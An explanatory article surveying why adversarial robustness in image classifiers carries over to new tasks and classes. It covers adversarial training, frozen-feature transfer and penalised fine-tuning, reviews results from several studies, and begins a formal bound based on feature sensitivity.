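# Why adversarial robustness carries over to new tasks and classes: proposed explanations and formal guarantees

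## What it means for robustness to carry over

A neural network trained to resist small malicious changes to its inputs on one task tends to keep part of that resistance on another task, or on classes of input for which its trainers never simulated an attack. This is called robustness transfer. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". The interest is partly practical, because a developer who starts from a network that someone else has made robust may not have to train for robustness again on each new task. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, wrote that such training often takes ten or more times as long as ordinary training and works poorly when the task has few labelled images. Experiments show that transfer often succeeds in part, but the reasons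 are less clear. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, wrote that it "remains poorly understood" and offered what they described as the first theoretical results on it.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such inputs for deep image classifiers by searching for the change that most increased the network's prediction error. The perturbations were hardly visible, yet the network changed its label. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, because the boundary at which the label changes is far from a typical image in most directions and very close in only a few, which are the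 directions an attacker looks for (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*).

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples relative to an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. An adversarial example is any valid image z that lies within a distance ε of x and that the classifier assigns to a different class. The number ε, called the perturbation budget, is meaningful only with a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker with an L2 budget can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. An L∞ budget of 8, common in this literature, lets every pixel value change by up to 8 on a scale from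 0 to 255.

Adversarial training is the standard defence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already trained networks on adversarial examples that they made with a fast one-step method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote the aim as a single optimisation problem, which most later work has adopted:

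$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and 𝒟 is the distribution of such pairs, over which 𝔼 takes the average. The network's weights are θ, and δ is a perturbation whose size ‖δ‖ can be at most the budget ε. The loss L grows as the network's output for x + δ departs from y. In the inner maximization, an attacker finds the allowed perturbation that produces the largest loss for fixed weights. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep even this loss small. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

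Mądry and colleagues stress that a network with a value near zero for this objective would resist every attack within the budget. For a deep network, though, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so in practice trainers use the worst perturbation that an attack finds. The objective also refers to only one distribution, so it does not reward robustness on images from other tasks, which is why robustness transfer is puzzling.

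Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack in training and testing, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then moves the image back inside the budget. AutoAttack runs four attacks that need no tuning by the user, two of which are improved versions of PGD. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for any new defence.

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly without an attack, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy always depends on the attack, since a stronger one may find adversarial examples that a weaker one missed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Shafahi and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 95.01% for an ordinarily trained network and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under a 20-step PGD attack with an L∞ budget of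 8. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.84% robust accuracy. That network is robust only in a relative sense, since it still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images, and its robustness comes with a loss of almost eight points of clean accuracy.

### Adapting a network: features, heads and demonstrations

To separate what a network could carry over to a new task, Nern and colleagues write a classifier as f(x) = W·g(x). The feature extractor g consists of all the layers that turn an image x into a vector of numbers called features. The head W is a matrix with one row for each class. Multiplying it by the feature vector gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. An attacker changes only x, so any harm must come through a change in g(x). If g(x) barely changes, the head receives nearly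 the same input as before, whatever task the head is for. The amount of change a given head can tolerate can be calculated, and it depends on both W and g.

A developer first trains a network on a source task and then adapts it to a downstream task. In fixed-feature transfer, the developer freezes g, discards the old head and trains a new one on clean (unattacked) images from the downstream task. The new head has relatively few weights to train. It had roughly 2,048 × 100 when Shafahi and colleagues moved a network from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Full fine-tuning instead retrains all the source network's weights, including g. Because the downstream images are clean, this retraining does not reward resistance to attack, and Shafahi and colleagues found that the network sometimes loses the features that provide it. Developers can also retrain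 only the last few blocks of layers.

Some developers repeat adversarial training during fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network may well be more robust, but part of its robustness then comes from training on attacks against the downstream task, so one can no longer tell how much carried over from pretraining. The term "robustness transfer" is best kept for robust accuracy on tasks or classes for which no adversarial examples were available in training.

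Robustness can also carry over between classes within a single task. In *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing all Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) divided a training set into two parts, A and B, and trained one network on both, but constructed adversarial examples only for A. They started with one class in A and gradually added more. The extractor, the head and the task stay the same throughout, so the relevant measure is robust accuracy on the classes in B. Any robustness on those classes must come from training on attacks against the classes in A.

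In-context learning lets a model take on a new task without any change to its weights. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, receives a sequence of labelled examples followed by an unlabelled query, and predicts the query's label from the pattern in the examples. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) analyses a version in which the labelled examples are clean and the attacker may alter only the query. The trainer has simulated attacks on many earlier tasks, but on none of the new ones.

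### Three claims about transfer

In research on adversarial robustness, "transfer" has at least three meanings. Robustness transfer here means that a network made robust on one task or set of classes also resists attacks on another, as measured by robust accuracy.

A separate claim is that robust networks are better starting points for new tasks even when the resulting model is never attacked. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that networks started from robust ImageNet models had higher clean accuracy on new datasets, especially when those datasets had few training images. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) examines the same question on 12 datasets. Robustness can transfer even when clean accuracy does not improve. When Shafahi and colleagues froze the features of CIFAR-100 networks and trained new heads for CIFAR-10, the robust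 source network gave lower clean accuracy than the ordinary one (72.05% against 83.05%) but higher accuracy under attack (17.70% against 0.00%).

The remaining claim is that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that a perturbation could mislead a network trained on a different subset of the data. An attacker who cannot inspect a target can therefore prepare the attack on a substitute network of their own. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that robust networks make good substitutes. They assembled 36 network architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and from these chose eight substitutes and sixteen targets. On each substitute they made adversarial versions of 2,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ budget of 16, then measured how many the targets still classified correctly.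 Lower figures mean that the attack transferred better.

| Network used to make the attack | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks generated on robust networks worked better against both kinds of target, and they worked best against other robust networks. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks with a budget of 2 and attacked them with one eight times as large, so the figure of 13.16% does not show that the networks failed within the range they were trained for. The researchers suggest that robust networks come to rely on the same recognisable parts of an object, so a perturbation that disrupts those parts misleads many networks at once. They support this with a few maps of which pixels influence a prediction, which make the explanation plausible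 but do not settle it. For an ostrich, the robust network depended on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one depended on feather texture and patches of background.

These results are consistent with robustness transfer, because all the networks in the experiment perform the same ImageNet task and none is adapted to another. A hardened network could well pass on useful robustness to a downstream task and also be an excellent tool for attacking other networks.

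### Regularity, explanation and guarantee

Different kinds of evidence about robustness transfer support quite different conclusions. One kind is an empirical regularity, or a pattern in measurements. In six pairings of source and downstream data that Shafahi and colleagues tried with frozen features, robust sources gave between 11.63% and 25.16% accuracy under PGD, while ordinary sources never gave more than 0.05%. This strong pattern is a reasonable basis for expecting something similar from similar networks and data, but it doesn't establish how similar they have to be.

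A good explanation supplies a mechanism and makes testable predictions. Shafahi and colleagues argue that an adversarially trained network's robustness lies mainly in its feature extractor. If so, retraining the last layers on clean images should do little harm, and retraining earlier layers too should do a lot. In their experiments, robust accuracy held up when they retrained only the final layers, then dropped suddenly as they retrained more of the network. This is decent evidence for where the robustness lies, but it doesn't explain why features learned from attacks on one set of images should remain stable under attack on images of something else. It also gives no figure for the robust accuracy a developer can expect on a new task.

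A guarantee is a theorem. It covers every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has yet invented, and it is worth as much as those assumptions are realistic. Anyone who wants to prove a guarantee of robustness transfer has to specify at least the following:

- **The networks.** An ordinarily trained network usually has no robustness to hand on, so the proof must use some property of the source network, such as its architecture, the way someone trained it, or a measurement of how far an attack can move its features.
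- **The downstream tasks.** No theorem can promise high robust accuracy on all of them. If two images of different classes lie less than 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the same image halfway between, and no classifier can then be right about both. The lowest error under attack that any classifier could reach on a task is its robust Bayes error. A guarantee must either restrict the tasks, compare the network with this limit, or make its conclusion conditional on something that one measures on the task.
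- **The budget, with its norm.** Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks against elastic deformations, which shift parts of an image about. At larger budgets this training generally improved accuracy against strong deformations and reduced it against all the other attacks they tried. Protection against one kind of change does not in general extend to another of comparable strength.
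- **The adaptation.** A proof that relies on frozen features no longer applies once a developer fine-tunes them.

The theorems of Nern and colleagues hold for any downstream task with a linear head on a fixed feature extractor, but their conclusion depends on how far an allowed perturbation moves the features, which must be determined for each network and set of images. Kumano reaches a stronger conclusion from much stronger assumptions. The networks are linear transformers, a simplified kind of transformer, with enough layers and adversarial training across many tasks. Each task has two classes, with inputs from Gaussian distributions that share one mean and one covariance up to a rotation. The attacker has an L2 budget smaller than the length of the mean vector, and the network adapts to a task through clean examples in its input. A photograph classifier with a new head meets almost none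 of these conditions, but when they hold, the transformer's error under attack approaches the robust Bayes error as the number of training tasks and the number of examples both grow.

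## Transfer between tasks: frozen features and fine-tuning

In 2019 Shafahi and colleagues measured how much robustness a network inherits from its source task by adapting adversarially trained networks on clean images only and then attacking the adapted networks. Much recent work on robust fine-tuning uses adversarial examples on the target task as well, because it aims to produce the most robust model a developer has the resources to train. The robust accuracies in that work are often higher, but they do not measure how much robustness was inherited from the source task.

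### New heads on frozen features

Shafahi and colleagues used Mądry and colleagues' robust network as their source network for CIFAR-10, and trained their own for CIFAR-100 with the same settings and an L∞ budget of 8. For ImageNet, they used a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, with a budget of 5 because robust ImageNet networks do not withstand budgets as large as CIFAR networks do. The ImageNet network classified 59.05% of clean images correctly and about 27% under a 20-step PGD attack. They also split the CIFAR-100 classes randomly into two sets of fifty and trained a robust network on only one set.

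In each case they used fixed-feature transfer with a linear head. For the ImageNet network, they first enlarged the CIFAR images from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the accuracy, under the same attack, of a network adversarially trained on the downstream task itself.

| Source task | Downstream task | L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Under PGD after direct adversarial training |
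|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of CIFAR-100 | Same half | 8 | 64.96% | 25.16% | not reported |
| Half of CIFAR-100 | Other half | 8 | 58.48% | 15.86% | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 45.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 41.59% | 11.63% | 22.76% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 53.11% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 29.54% |

Where a classifier trained directly for robustness on the target task is available for comparison, the transferred robust accuracy is between 39% and 51% of that classifier's. This is substantial, since ordinary source networks transferred almost no robustness, but a developer who needs the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier would still do better to train one directly.

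Shafahi and colleagues drew a more optimistic conclusion from the split of CIFAR-100. Across the two halves, the transferred networks averaged 61.72% clean accuracy and 20.51% accuracy under attack. The researchers considered these results close to the 59.87% and 22.76% of a network they trained adversarially on all hundred classes. However, the comparison favors the transferred networks because each chooses among fifty classes, which is easier than choosing among a hundred, so similar percentages do not mean similar robustness.

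The case for transfer is stronger when the downstream task has few labelled images. Shafahi and colleagues reduced the number of CIFAR-100 training images per class and compared a new head on frozen ImageNet features with two methods that train on adversarial CIFAR-100 examples: adversarial training from scratch and adversarial fine-tuning of the robust ImageNet network. With very few images per class, the frozen features gave the best clean and robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning produced the more robust network, although it took about three times as long.

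They also tried heads with more than one layer. A linear head on the ImageNet features could fit only 88.84% of the clean CIFAR-100 training images, which suggested that a larger head might do better. Larger heads fit the training images perfectly but were no more accurate on new clean images. Accuracy under PGD seemed to improve with every added layer, even with features from an ordinary network, where it rose from 0.00% with no hidden layer to 6.61% with five.

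Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the PGD attack was failing, because the gradient of the loss can become too small for PGD to follow when a network fits its data perfectly. They switched to an attack by Carlini and Wagner, whose loss function does not flatten out in the same way. Accuracy with the ordinary features fell back to 0.00%, while the networks with robust features stayed robust. This supports the view that the robustness comes from the feature extractor. It also shows that a few points of apparent robustness on a downstream task may mean only that the attack failed.

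### Retraining the rest of the network

Freezing the features limits how well a network can fit a new task, so developers usually prefer to retrain more of it. Shafahi and colleagues first tested how this affects robustness without changing the task. They divided their robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks into 17 blocks of layers, reset the last block to random weights, and retrained it on clean images from the same dataset. They then repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on. Accuracy under attack rose slightly when they retrained only the final normalization and linear layers, but as they retrained more blocks, it fell in the sudden drop already described.

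The task stays the same here, so a mismatch between source and downstream images cannot explain the loss of robustness. Clean training is enough to cause it. However, the test is harsher than ordinary fine-tuning, because resetting a block erases the robust weights that fine-tuning would start from.

Starting from robust weights does little by itself to keep a fine-tuned network robust. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned an entire robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-10 images, with almost no constraint on how much the features could change. Compared with freezing the features, this raised clean accuracy from 72.05% to 89.07% but lowered accuracy under attack from 17.70% to 0.61%.

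Their remedy adapts Learning without Forgetting, a method that Li and Hoiem had developed to stop a network losing its old skills as it acquires new ones. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\min_{W,\theta}\; L\big(W g_{\theta}(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\big\|\,g_{\theta}(x)-g_{\theta^*}(x)\,\big\|_2$$

Here g with weights θ is the extractor in training, g with weights θ* is the robust source extractor, which stays fixed, and W is the new head. The first term is the usual loss on clean downstream images. The second grows as the features of an image move away from the ones that the source network gave it, and λ sets how much this matters. With λ at zero the formula describes ordinary fine-tuning, and a very large λ has nearly the effect of freezing the features. The procedure runs as follows:

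1. Pass every downstream training image through the robust source network once, and store its feature vector.
2. Train only the new head for 10,000 iterations, so that it fits the existing features.
3. Train the extractor and the head together for another 10,000 iterations with the penalty switched on, leaving the batch-normalization parameters as they are.

Storing the vectors saves computation because the source network doesn't have to run again during training. But it also rules out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image, because the altered copies have noticeably different features from the originals.

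| Transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD (L∞ budget 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust source, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| Robust source, λ = 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| Robust source, λ = 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| Robust source, λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| Robust source, λ = 0.01 | 77.73% | 17.55% |
| Robust source, λ = 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Robust source, frozen features | 72.05% | 17.70% |
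| Ordinary source, frozen features | 83.05% | 0.00% |

A λ of 0.005 gives about seven points more clean accuracy than frozen features, with almost no loss of robustness. Clean accuracy is still almost four points below that of the ordinary source network. Results on the split of CIFAR-100 are similar. With λ at 0.01, clean accuracy on the new half rose from 58.48% to 63.32%, and accuracy under attack hardly changed (15.68% against 15.86%).

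The penalty's success is a little surprising because it compares the two networks only on clean images. A network could match every stored vector and still react strongly to small perturbations of the same images. In these experiments, that mostly does not happen once λ is large enough, perhaps because training starts from robust weights and the penalty keeps the weights close to those values. Shafahi and colleagues show experimentally that the penalty works but do not prove it.

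### Clean accuracy and image corruptions

Two other studies are often cited in discussions of robustness transfer, although neither measures it. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues adapted ImageNet networks of four architectures to 12 image classification tasks, using clean images for the new tasks. With frozen features, the robust networks had higher average clean accuracy on all 12 tasks, although on three of them the difference was less than a quarter of a percentage point. The gain was largest on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy was 81.16% with a robust source network and 60.08% with an ordinary one. After full fine-tuning, the robust networks led by at most about three points, and on three tasks the ordinary networks matched or slightly beat them.

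These clean accuracies show that robust features help tell new classes apart, but an attacker may still be able to change those features easily. Salman and colleagues trained networks with L2 budgets of different sizes and, for each task, reported the one with the best clean accuracy. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but it tended to be about ten times smaller for the other tasks. A network trained with such a small budget may have little robustness to transfer.

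Even the benefit to clean accuracy depends on the set-up. Using frozen ImageNet features on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues got 95.50% accuracy from a robust source model and 81.29% from a standard one, while Shafahi and colleagues got 88.33% from the robust model and 90.49% from the standard one. The two groups used different norms and architectures, and only Salman and colleagues searched for the best perturbation budget.

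Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested networks on 15 synthetic corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow, after adapting them without any special robustness training. Resistance to corruptions is a much weaker property than resistance to attacks, because corruptions are not chosen to fool a particular network. The study still helps show which properties of a network survive adaptation.

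Some of the robustness survived when the features were frozen. When the downstream task was to locate objects in photographs, noise lowered the performance of an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, by 36.09%. The loss was 16.39% for a ResNet-50 pretrained on heavily altered images, and 18.01% for a Swin Transformer, a network with a different architecture, without such pretraining. The advantage from the special pretraining did not last through full fine-tuning. The Swin Transformer then lost the least both in locating objects and in labelling every pixel of an image, and the ordinary ResNet-50 did best on CIFAR-10.

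Yamada and Otani explain this by saying that training on altered images stores the resistance in the weights, which fine-tuning overwrites, whereas resistance from the architecture survives because fine-tuning leaves the architecture unchanged. This fits their data, but they compared only two architectures. They also tried lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning so that the weights changed less. Corruption then reduced the network's performance less, but the network also performed worse on clean images, a trade-off similar to the one the penalty λ controls.

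They also fine-tuned four adversarially trained ResNet-50s and concluded that adversarial training does not help robustness transfer. This conclusion applies only to corruptions, because they did not attack the downstream models. Their measurements are also mixed. Networks with larger training budgets performed worse on clean images downstream, but lost a smaller share of that performance under corruption.

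### What ordinary pretraining passes on

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness*, asked whether a fragile source network makes the downstream model more fragile. They compared networks that started from ordinary ImageNet weights with networks of the same kind trained from scratch on the downstream task. They did not use adversarial examples to train any of these networks. Their main attack was a ten-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.5. They do not state the scale, but it must be 0 to 255, because on a scale from 0 to 1 this budget would let an attacker turn every picture a uniform grey. The budget is therefore a sixteenth of the 8 that Shafahi and colleagues used for CIFAR.

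Pretraining usually improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 57.33% for the network trained from scratch, 1.34% for the fully fine-tuned network and 0.00% for the network with frozen features. The fully fine-tuned network was nevertheless as accurate on clean images as the one trained from scratch. The gap in robustness was even larger on Alphabet, Zhang and colleagues' own set of noisy pictures of the 26 letters, where accuracy under attack was 99.92% for the network trained from scratch and 2.90% for the fine-tuned one.

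With ordinary source networks, full fine-tuning produced more robust models than freezing did on all seven datasets. Shafahi and colleagues saw the reverse with robust source networks. The two results are consistent if fine-tuning replaces source features with features learned from clean downstream images, since this would increase robustness when the source features are very fragile and reduce it when they are robust.

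To test whether the fragility came from ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used a universal perturbation, a single pattern that misleads a network when added to almost any image. They computed it on the ImageNet network and applied it to the downstream networks. It greatly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on those trained from scratch. In a related test on Alphabet, they computed a universal perturbation for the finished fine-tuned network and applied it to the same network at earlier stages of training. It misled the network almost from the first batches, which suggests that the weakness was present from the start and not created by the downstream data.

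The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with AutoAttack and found much less robustness in the networks trained from scratch than PGD had shown. On Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, accuracy under attack fell from 40.23% with PGD to 5.61% with AutoAttack. So on most of the datasets, the network trained from scratch had little real robustness for pretraining to reduce. Their figures also contain two exceptions to their claim that fine-tuned networks did worse under every attack. One is on Flowers, where the fine-tuned network reached 11.35% under AutoAttack and the network trained from scratch reached 3.48%. The large gaps on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet remained under AutoAttack.

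In the same study, Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether robustness is inherited under full fine-tuning. They replaced the ordinary ImageNet weights with adversarially trained ones and again fine-tuned all the weights on clean images.

| Downstream dataset | Under PGD, ordinary source | Under PGD, robust source | Clean accuracy, robust source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 15.70% | 75.44% | 86.02% |
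| NICO (objects in varied settings) | 28.33% | 83.93% | 92.31% |
| Flowers | 27.86% | 77.98% | 86.23% |
| Cars | 18.57% | 45.49% | 61.87% |
| Food | 22.30% | 44.50% | 70.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.34% | 66.10% | 95.78% |
| Alphabet | 2.90% | 99.31% | 99.94% |

Robustness clearly remained after the retraining here, at least against PGD with this very small budget. On Pets, NICO and Flowers, the inherited robustness was higher than when Zhang and colleagues used adversarial examples in both pretraining and fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, which has far more images per class, adversarial fine-tuning raised robustness from 66.10% to 86.93%. Zhang and colleagues also propose a method that penalizes features that change sharply near a downstream image. It reached 88.63% on CIFAR-10, but it uses adversarial perturbations downstream because it searches for the worst nearby image at every step.

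### Adversarial examples in downstream training

By 2025 most researchers who wanted a robust downstream model were generating adversarial examples for the new task. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) states that high robustness still requires this and tries to make it faster. On one dataset of everyday objects, fine-tuning a Swin Transformer took 2.26 hours with clean images and 13.50 hours with adversarial examples from a seven-step PGD attack. Zhao and Bagchi replaced PGD with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Training from scratch with this attack often fails because the network can suddenly lose all its resistance to stronger attacks. They saw no such failure at perturbation budgets of 4 and 8 when they started from robust ImageNet weights. Training took a quarter as long as with PGD, and at a budget of 8 the Swin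 Transformer lost an average of 1.39 points of robust accuracy.

Every model in the study trained on adversarial examples, so none of its figures measures inherited robustness alone, but its comparison of full fine-tuning with frozen features is still relevant. When the extractor is frozen, adversarial training of the head cannot change how far an attack moves the features; it can only place the class boundaries more favourably. The results below are for the Swin Transformer with PGD training and a perturbation budget of 8.

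| Downstream dataset | Robust accuracy, head only | Robust accuracy, all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 34.15% | 24.48% |
| Caltech-256 (everyday objects) | 53.43% | 50.24% |
| Flowers | 41.63% | 48.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.75% | 36.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.19% | 60.08% |

On the CIFAR datasets, retraining the extractor added a great deal of robustness that the ImageNet features lacked. On Stanford Dogs it removed some, even though the training was adversarial, and the loss also appeared under AutoAttack (26.3% with only the head retrained, 20.2% with all weights retrained). ImageNet contains many dog breeds, so its robust features probably already suit that task. Zhao and Bagchi recovered the loss with Robust Linear Initialization, which trains the head adversarially before retraining all weights, and robust accuracy on Stanford Dogs rose to 36.56%. The loss likely occurred because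 a new head starts with random weights, and early updates passing through it disturb good features. Shafahi and colleagues also train the head separately, which guards against this disturbance.

A robust source network is not always the best starting point when downstream training uses adversarial examples. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained architectures on six datasets, with two robust training losses and three ways of updating the weights, for 1,440 configurations. Convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often performed best, ahead of networks with robust pretraining. However, *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) describes cases in which adversarial fine-tuning from ordinary weights ended close to random guessing, depending on the network and the task. The networks began to adapt to the new task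 only late in training, and the paper proposes varying the budget ε during training to remedy this. Both studies concern robustness acquired downstream.

Other recent methods leave most of a large pretrained network unchanged and add robust parts to it. In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) insert a small adapter module between two layers of a network and train it on adversarially perturbed features. In one CIFAR-10 test, accuracy was 94.3% on clean images and 97.6% under PGD. Accuracy was higher under attack because Wu and colleagues build their attacks on the original network rather than the complete model, assuming that the attacker cannot see the adapter. If the attacker does obtain the adapter, they report, robustness falls to that of the original network. The test also uses the dataset that the network was pretrained for, so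 it involves no new task.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) is more relevant to whether later tasks inherit robustness. Developers can download an encoder, which is a feature extractor, and use it for many tasks. An attacker can download the same encoder and prepare perturbations that mislead whatever is built on it. Lei and colleagues want a single round of adversarial tuning to protect all later tasks. They tune two public encoders on adversarial examples and train a third on clean local images. Each encoder gets its own head, and the system chooses between them by their confidence, since a network tends to be more confident on inputs that resemble its training data.

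They report gains in robustness of more than 73% in some cases, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. Whether such a gain counts as inherited depends on the dataset used for tuning. If it is also the downstream dataset, as in their main comparison of clean accuracies, training has already included adversarial examples for the task. If the downstream task is new, the robustness must be inherited from the tuned encoders. In both cases the attacks come from the public encoder, and an attacker who knew all three encoders and the selection rule could attack the whole system. The gains are therefore not comparable with the figures of Shafahi and colleagues, who attacked the complete downstream network.

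### How much survives, and how distance matters

Robust accuracy on a new task depends on how many images the network classifies correctly without an attack and how many of those it still classifies correctly under attack. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy isolates the second factor. For the frozen features of Shafahi and colleagues, this ratio is 39% when only the head is new and the fifty classes stay the same. It is 27% for the other fifty classes of CIFAR-100, and between 22% and 28% for the four transfers from one dataset to another, two of which used the smaller budget of 5.

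Shafahi and colleagues concluded that robustness transfers better between similar datasets. By this measure, however, robustness clearly drops when moving to new classes, but drops little further when moving to a different dataset. Most of the variation in raw robust accuracy across the new tasks follows clean accuracy, which is lowest (41.59%) when features learned from ten classes are used to separate a hundred. Six pairings, with a single random split of CIFAR-100, are too few to settle whether similarity between datasets matters.

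After full fine-tuning on clean images, a network attacked with a perturbation budget of 8 keeps less than 1% of its clean accuracy in the one transfer for which Shafahi and colleagues report this result. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.5, and their networks kept between 63% and 99%. The networks and datasets also differ, but the sixteenfold difference in budget is probably the main reason for the gap. Fine-tuning seems to reduce the range of perturbations a network withstands, but not to zero, so the claim that robustness "survives fine-tuning" means little without a stated budget.

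Fine-tuning loses much more robustness when the task changes. When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned their robust CIFAR-100 network on clean images of the same hundred classes, a penalty of λ = 0.00001 was enough to keep accuracy under attack at 21.83%, close to the original 22.76%. A penalty a hundred times stronger left only 4.70% on CIFAR-10 and 1.92% on the split of CIFAR-100. New classes evidently pull the features away from their robust values far more strongly than the old ones, even when the images come from the same collection.

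Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between tasks by comparing how the ImageNet network's features are distributed on ImageNet and on each downstream dataset. The further a dataset was from ImageNet, the larger the share of accuracy that networks with ordinary pretraining lost under attack. Beyond a certain distance, as with CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, they lost almost all of it. This pattern does not hold for robust pretraining. Robustly pretrained networks keep 99% of their clean accuracy under attack on Alphabet, more than on any other dataset, compared with 69% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on Food. Letters are easy to tell apart even after a small perturbation, as the results for the network trained from scratch on Alphabet had already shown. Robustness after transfer therefore depends on the difficulty of the downstream task as well as its distance from the source.

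An explanation of transfer has to account for three findings: robustness partly survives when features are frozen, much of it is lost under clean retraining at the usual budgets, and the effect of distance depends on both the source network and the task. Another measurement by Zhang and colleagues suggests looking at the feature extractor. They computed how much a small change to an Alphabet image can alter its features, relative to the size of the change. The average was 367.4 for features from an ordinary ImageNet network and 32.9 for features learned on Alphabet itself. The images and permitted changes were the same in both cases, so the elevenfold difference comes from the extractor alone.

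## Bounding downstream robustness by the sensitivity of the features

Stable features would protect any head that uses them, but a robust source classifier does not necessarily have such features. Adversarial training on the source task only penalises feature changes that affect the source head's output.

### A robust classifier with a fragile feature

Take inputs with three coordinates. The values x₁ and x₃ are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and x₂ is always 0. An attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.2. The extractor computes two features:

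$$h_1 = x_1,\qquad h_2 = x_3 + 10\,x_2$$

The source task is to predict the sign of x₁, and the source classifier outputs the sign of h₁. Under every allowed attack, h₁ stays at least 0.8 away from zero, so this classifier is right on every input, attacked or not.

The downstream task is to predict the sign of x₃. A developer freezes the extractor and trains a head on clean inputs, where x₂ is 0 and h₂ therefore equals x₃. A head that outputs the sign of h₂ has 100% clean accuracy. When x₃ is 1, however, an attacker can lower x₃ to 0.8 and x₂ to −0.2, which makes h₂ equal to 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 and flips the prediction. Raising both by 0.2 flips it when x₃ is −1, so robust accuracy is 0%.

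A classifier that read x₃ directly would withstand every allowed attack on the downstream task, so the robust Bayes error is zero. But no head on h₁ and h₂ can exceed 50% robust accuracy, even if it has many layers and is adversarially trained. The attacker can move h₂ to exactly 0 from either class, and h₁ contains no information about x₃, so the head has to give the same answer to inputs with different labels.

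More adversarial training on the source task would not help either, because the source head gives h₂ no weight, so an attack on h₂ never raises the source loss. Real networks are rarely this simple, but the example shows that robust accuracy on the source task is not enough to guarantee robust accuracy downstream without an assumption about the extractor.

### The margin criterion

Nern and colleagues make that assumption about feature sensitivity. Write S(x) for the largest distance ‖g(x+δ) − g(x)‖₂ that an allowed perturbation δ can move the features of image x. Suppose the network assigns x to class y, and let j be any other class. The rows of the head for these classes are W_y and W_j, and the margin m_j is the amount by which the score of y exceeds the score of j on the clean image. Under attack, the difference between the two scores becomes

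$$(W_y-W_j)\cdot g(x+\delta)\;=\;m_j\;+\;(W_y-W_j)\cdot\big(g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big)$$

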